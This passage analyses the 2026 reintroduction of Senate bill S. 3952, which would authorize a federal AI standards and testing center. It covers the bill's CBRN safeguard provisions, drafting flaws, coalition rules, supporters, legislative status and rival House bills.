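The new bill's most useful addition to the center's functions is examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The 2024 text left it unclear whether guidance on "secure" AI would cover a model that gives dangerous advice. The new wording is still awkward because it refers to "unintended use" of AI to develop such threats, and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen does intend that use. The phrase presumably means uses that the developer did not intend. The center would also only have to examine the safeguards, which need not include testing whether they work.

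Several other additions fit the center well. It would write a toolkit for dealing with cyberattacks on AI systems and help federal agencies run their own evaluations. But it would also list occupations that need AI training, study weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and look for ways the government could use AI against fraud. That is a lot of work for an office with about $10 million a year, and much of it has little to do with testing models.

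The word "safety" no longer appears in section 22B, where the 2024 text had used it only in names. It still appears elsewhere in the bill, including in the list of suggested subjects for prize competitions. The sponsors expanded that list from nine broad subjects to 14, adding research on how to control and steer AI systems and how to prevent malicious use, but no agency would have to fund work on any of the subjects.

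The testing and confidentiality provisions barely changed, so most of their problems remain. The Energy Department would still share control of the testbeds without clear access to information that companies mark as confidential, and the bill still has no exception for a threat to national security. Neither version requires the center to test models before release. The 2026 bill still refers to the center's director, a position it would not create.

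The coalition provisions focus more openly on competition. Besides promoting American standards, the coalitions would support approaches to AI governance that "promote innovation and counter influence from foreign adversaries." Members would share ways to keep AI models secure and to protect basic research from exploitation by adversaries. The bar on China is unchanged.

Parts of section 201, on public data, look hastily edited. It still cites Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 13 months earlier. The 2024 text required the White House science office to choose 20 datasets under its duty to favor data that companies were unlikely to pay for. The new bill assigns that duty's old number to a different priority, data from federally funded research, but leaves the cross-reference unchanged. Read literally, the 20 datasets would now have to come from that research. MeriTalk reported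 that agencies would have to make at least 20 datasets public, but the Senate text requires only a list of 20 and makes creating or improving them optional.

The sponsors' press releases do not explain why section 304 disappeared. Cantwell had accepted it reluctantly in 2024, and by 2026 Trump had pursued many of the same aims through executive orders, so Republicans had less need for it. Cruz, now the committee's chair, could still try to restore the section at a markup. The sponsors may have kept the rules on outside staff to win his support, but this is a guess.

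Both releases also repeat claims from the April 2024 announcement that no longer match the bill's text. Young and Cantwell promised "clear transparency documentation standards," which the committee had removed in July 2024. Cantwell's release still has a heading about authorizing the "AI Safety Institute."

### Supporters and the bill's status

Much of the earlier coalition backed the bill again. TechNet, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Data Innovation and the software trade associations SIIA and BSA praised it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to pass it and then deal with AI's effects on workers and families. Paul Lekas of SIIA noted that the British institute had ten times the center's staff and funding. S. 3952 authorizes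 no money for the center, so it would not by itself close that gap.

The sponsors also had a better answer to the charge that they were preserving a Biden program. By then, a Republican administration had named the center the bill would authorize and had chosen to keep it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning policy group, argued that the bill supported Trump's AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science.

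As of April 2026, the latest action on the reintroduced bill was an order for a star print (a corrected reprint), according to the bill tracker The Lobby News. In early September, PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced, the same stage as in February. It will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the session.

A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, moved faster. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House bill would establish an AI center by amending the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, while S. 3952 would amend the NIST Act. As in 2024, the two chambers would have to agree on one text.

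Congress could also authorize the center in a broader AI bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a section on it in the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Another House bill, H.R. 8516, also has one, according to the U.S. Congress. Obernolte had said early in the year that he wanted the center to lead in developing industry-specific AI standards, MeriTalk reported.

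A broader bill would have more powerful supporters than S. 3952, but also more opponents. Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to override state AI laws, and Republicans in Congress were working with his administration on a national framework. If they put the center in the same bill as the framework, senators who agree about voluntary standards could still block it over states' rights.
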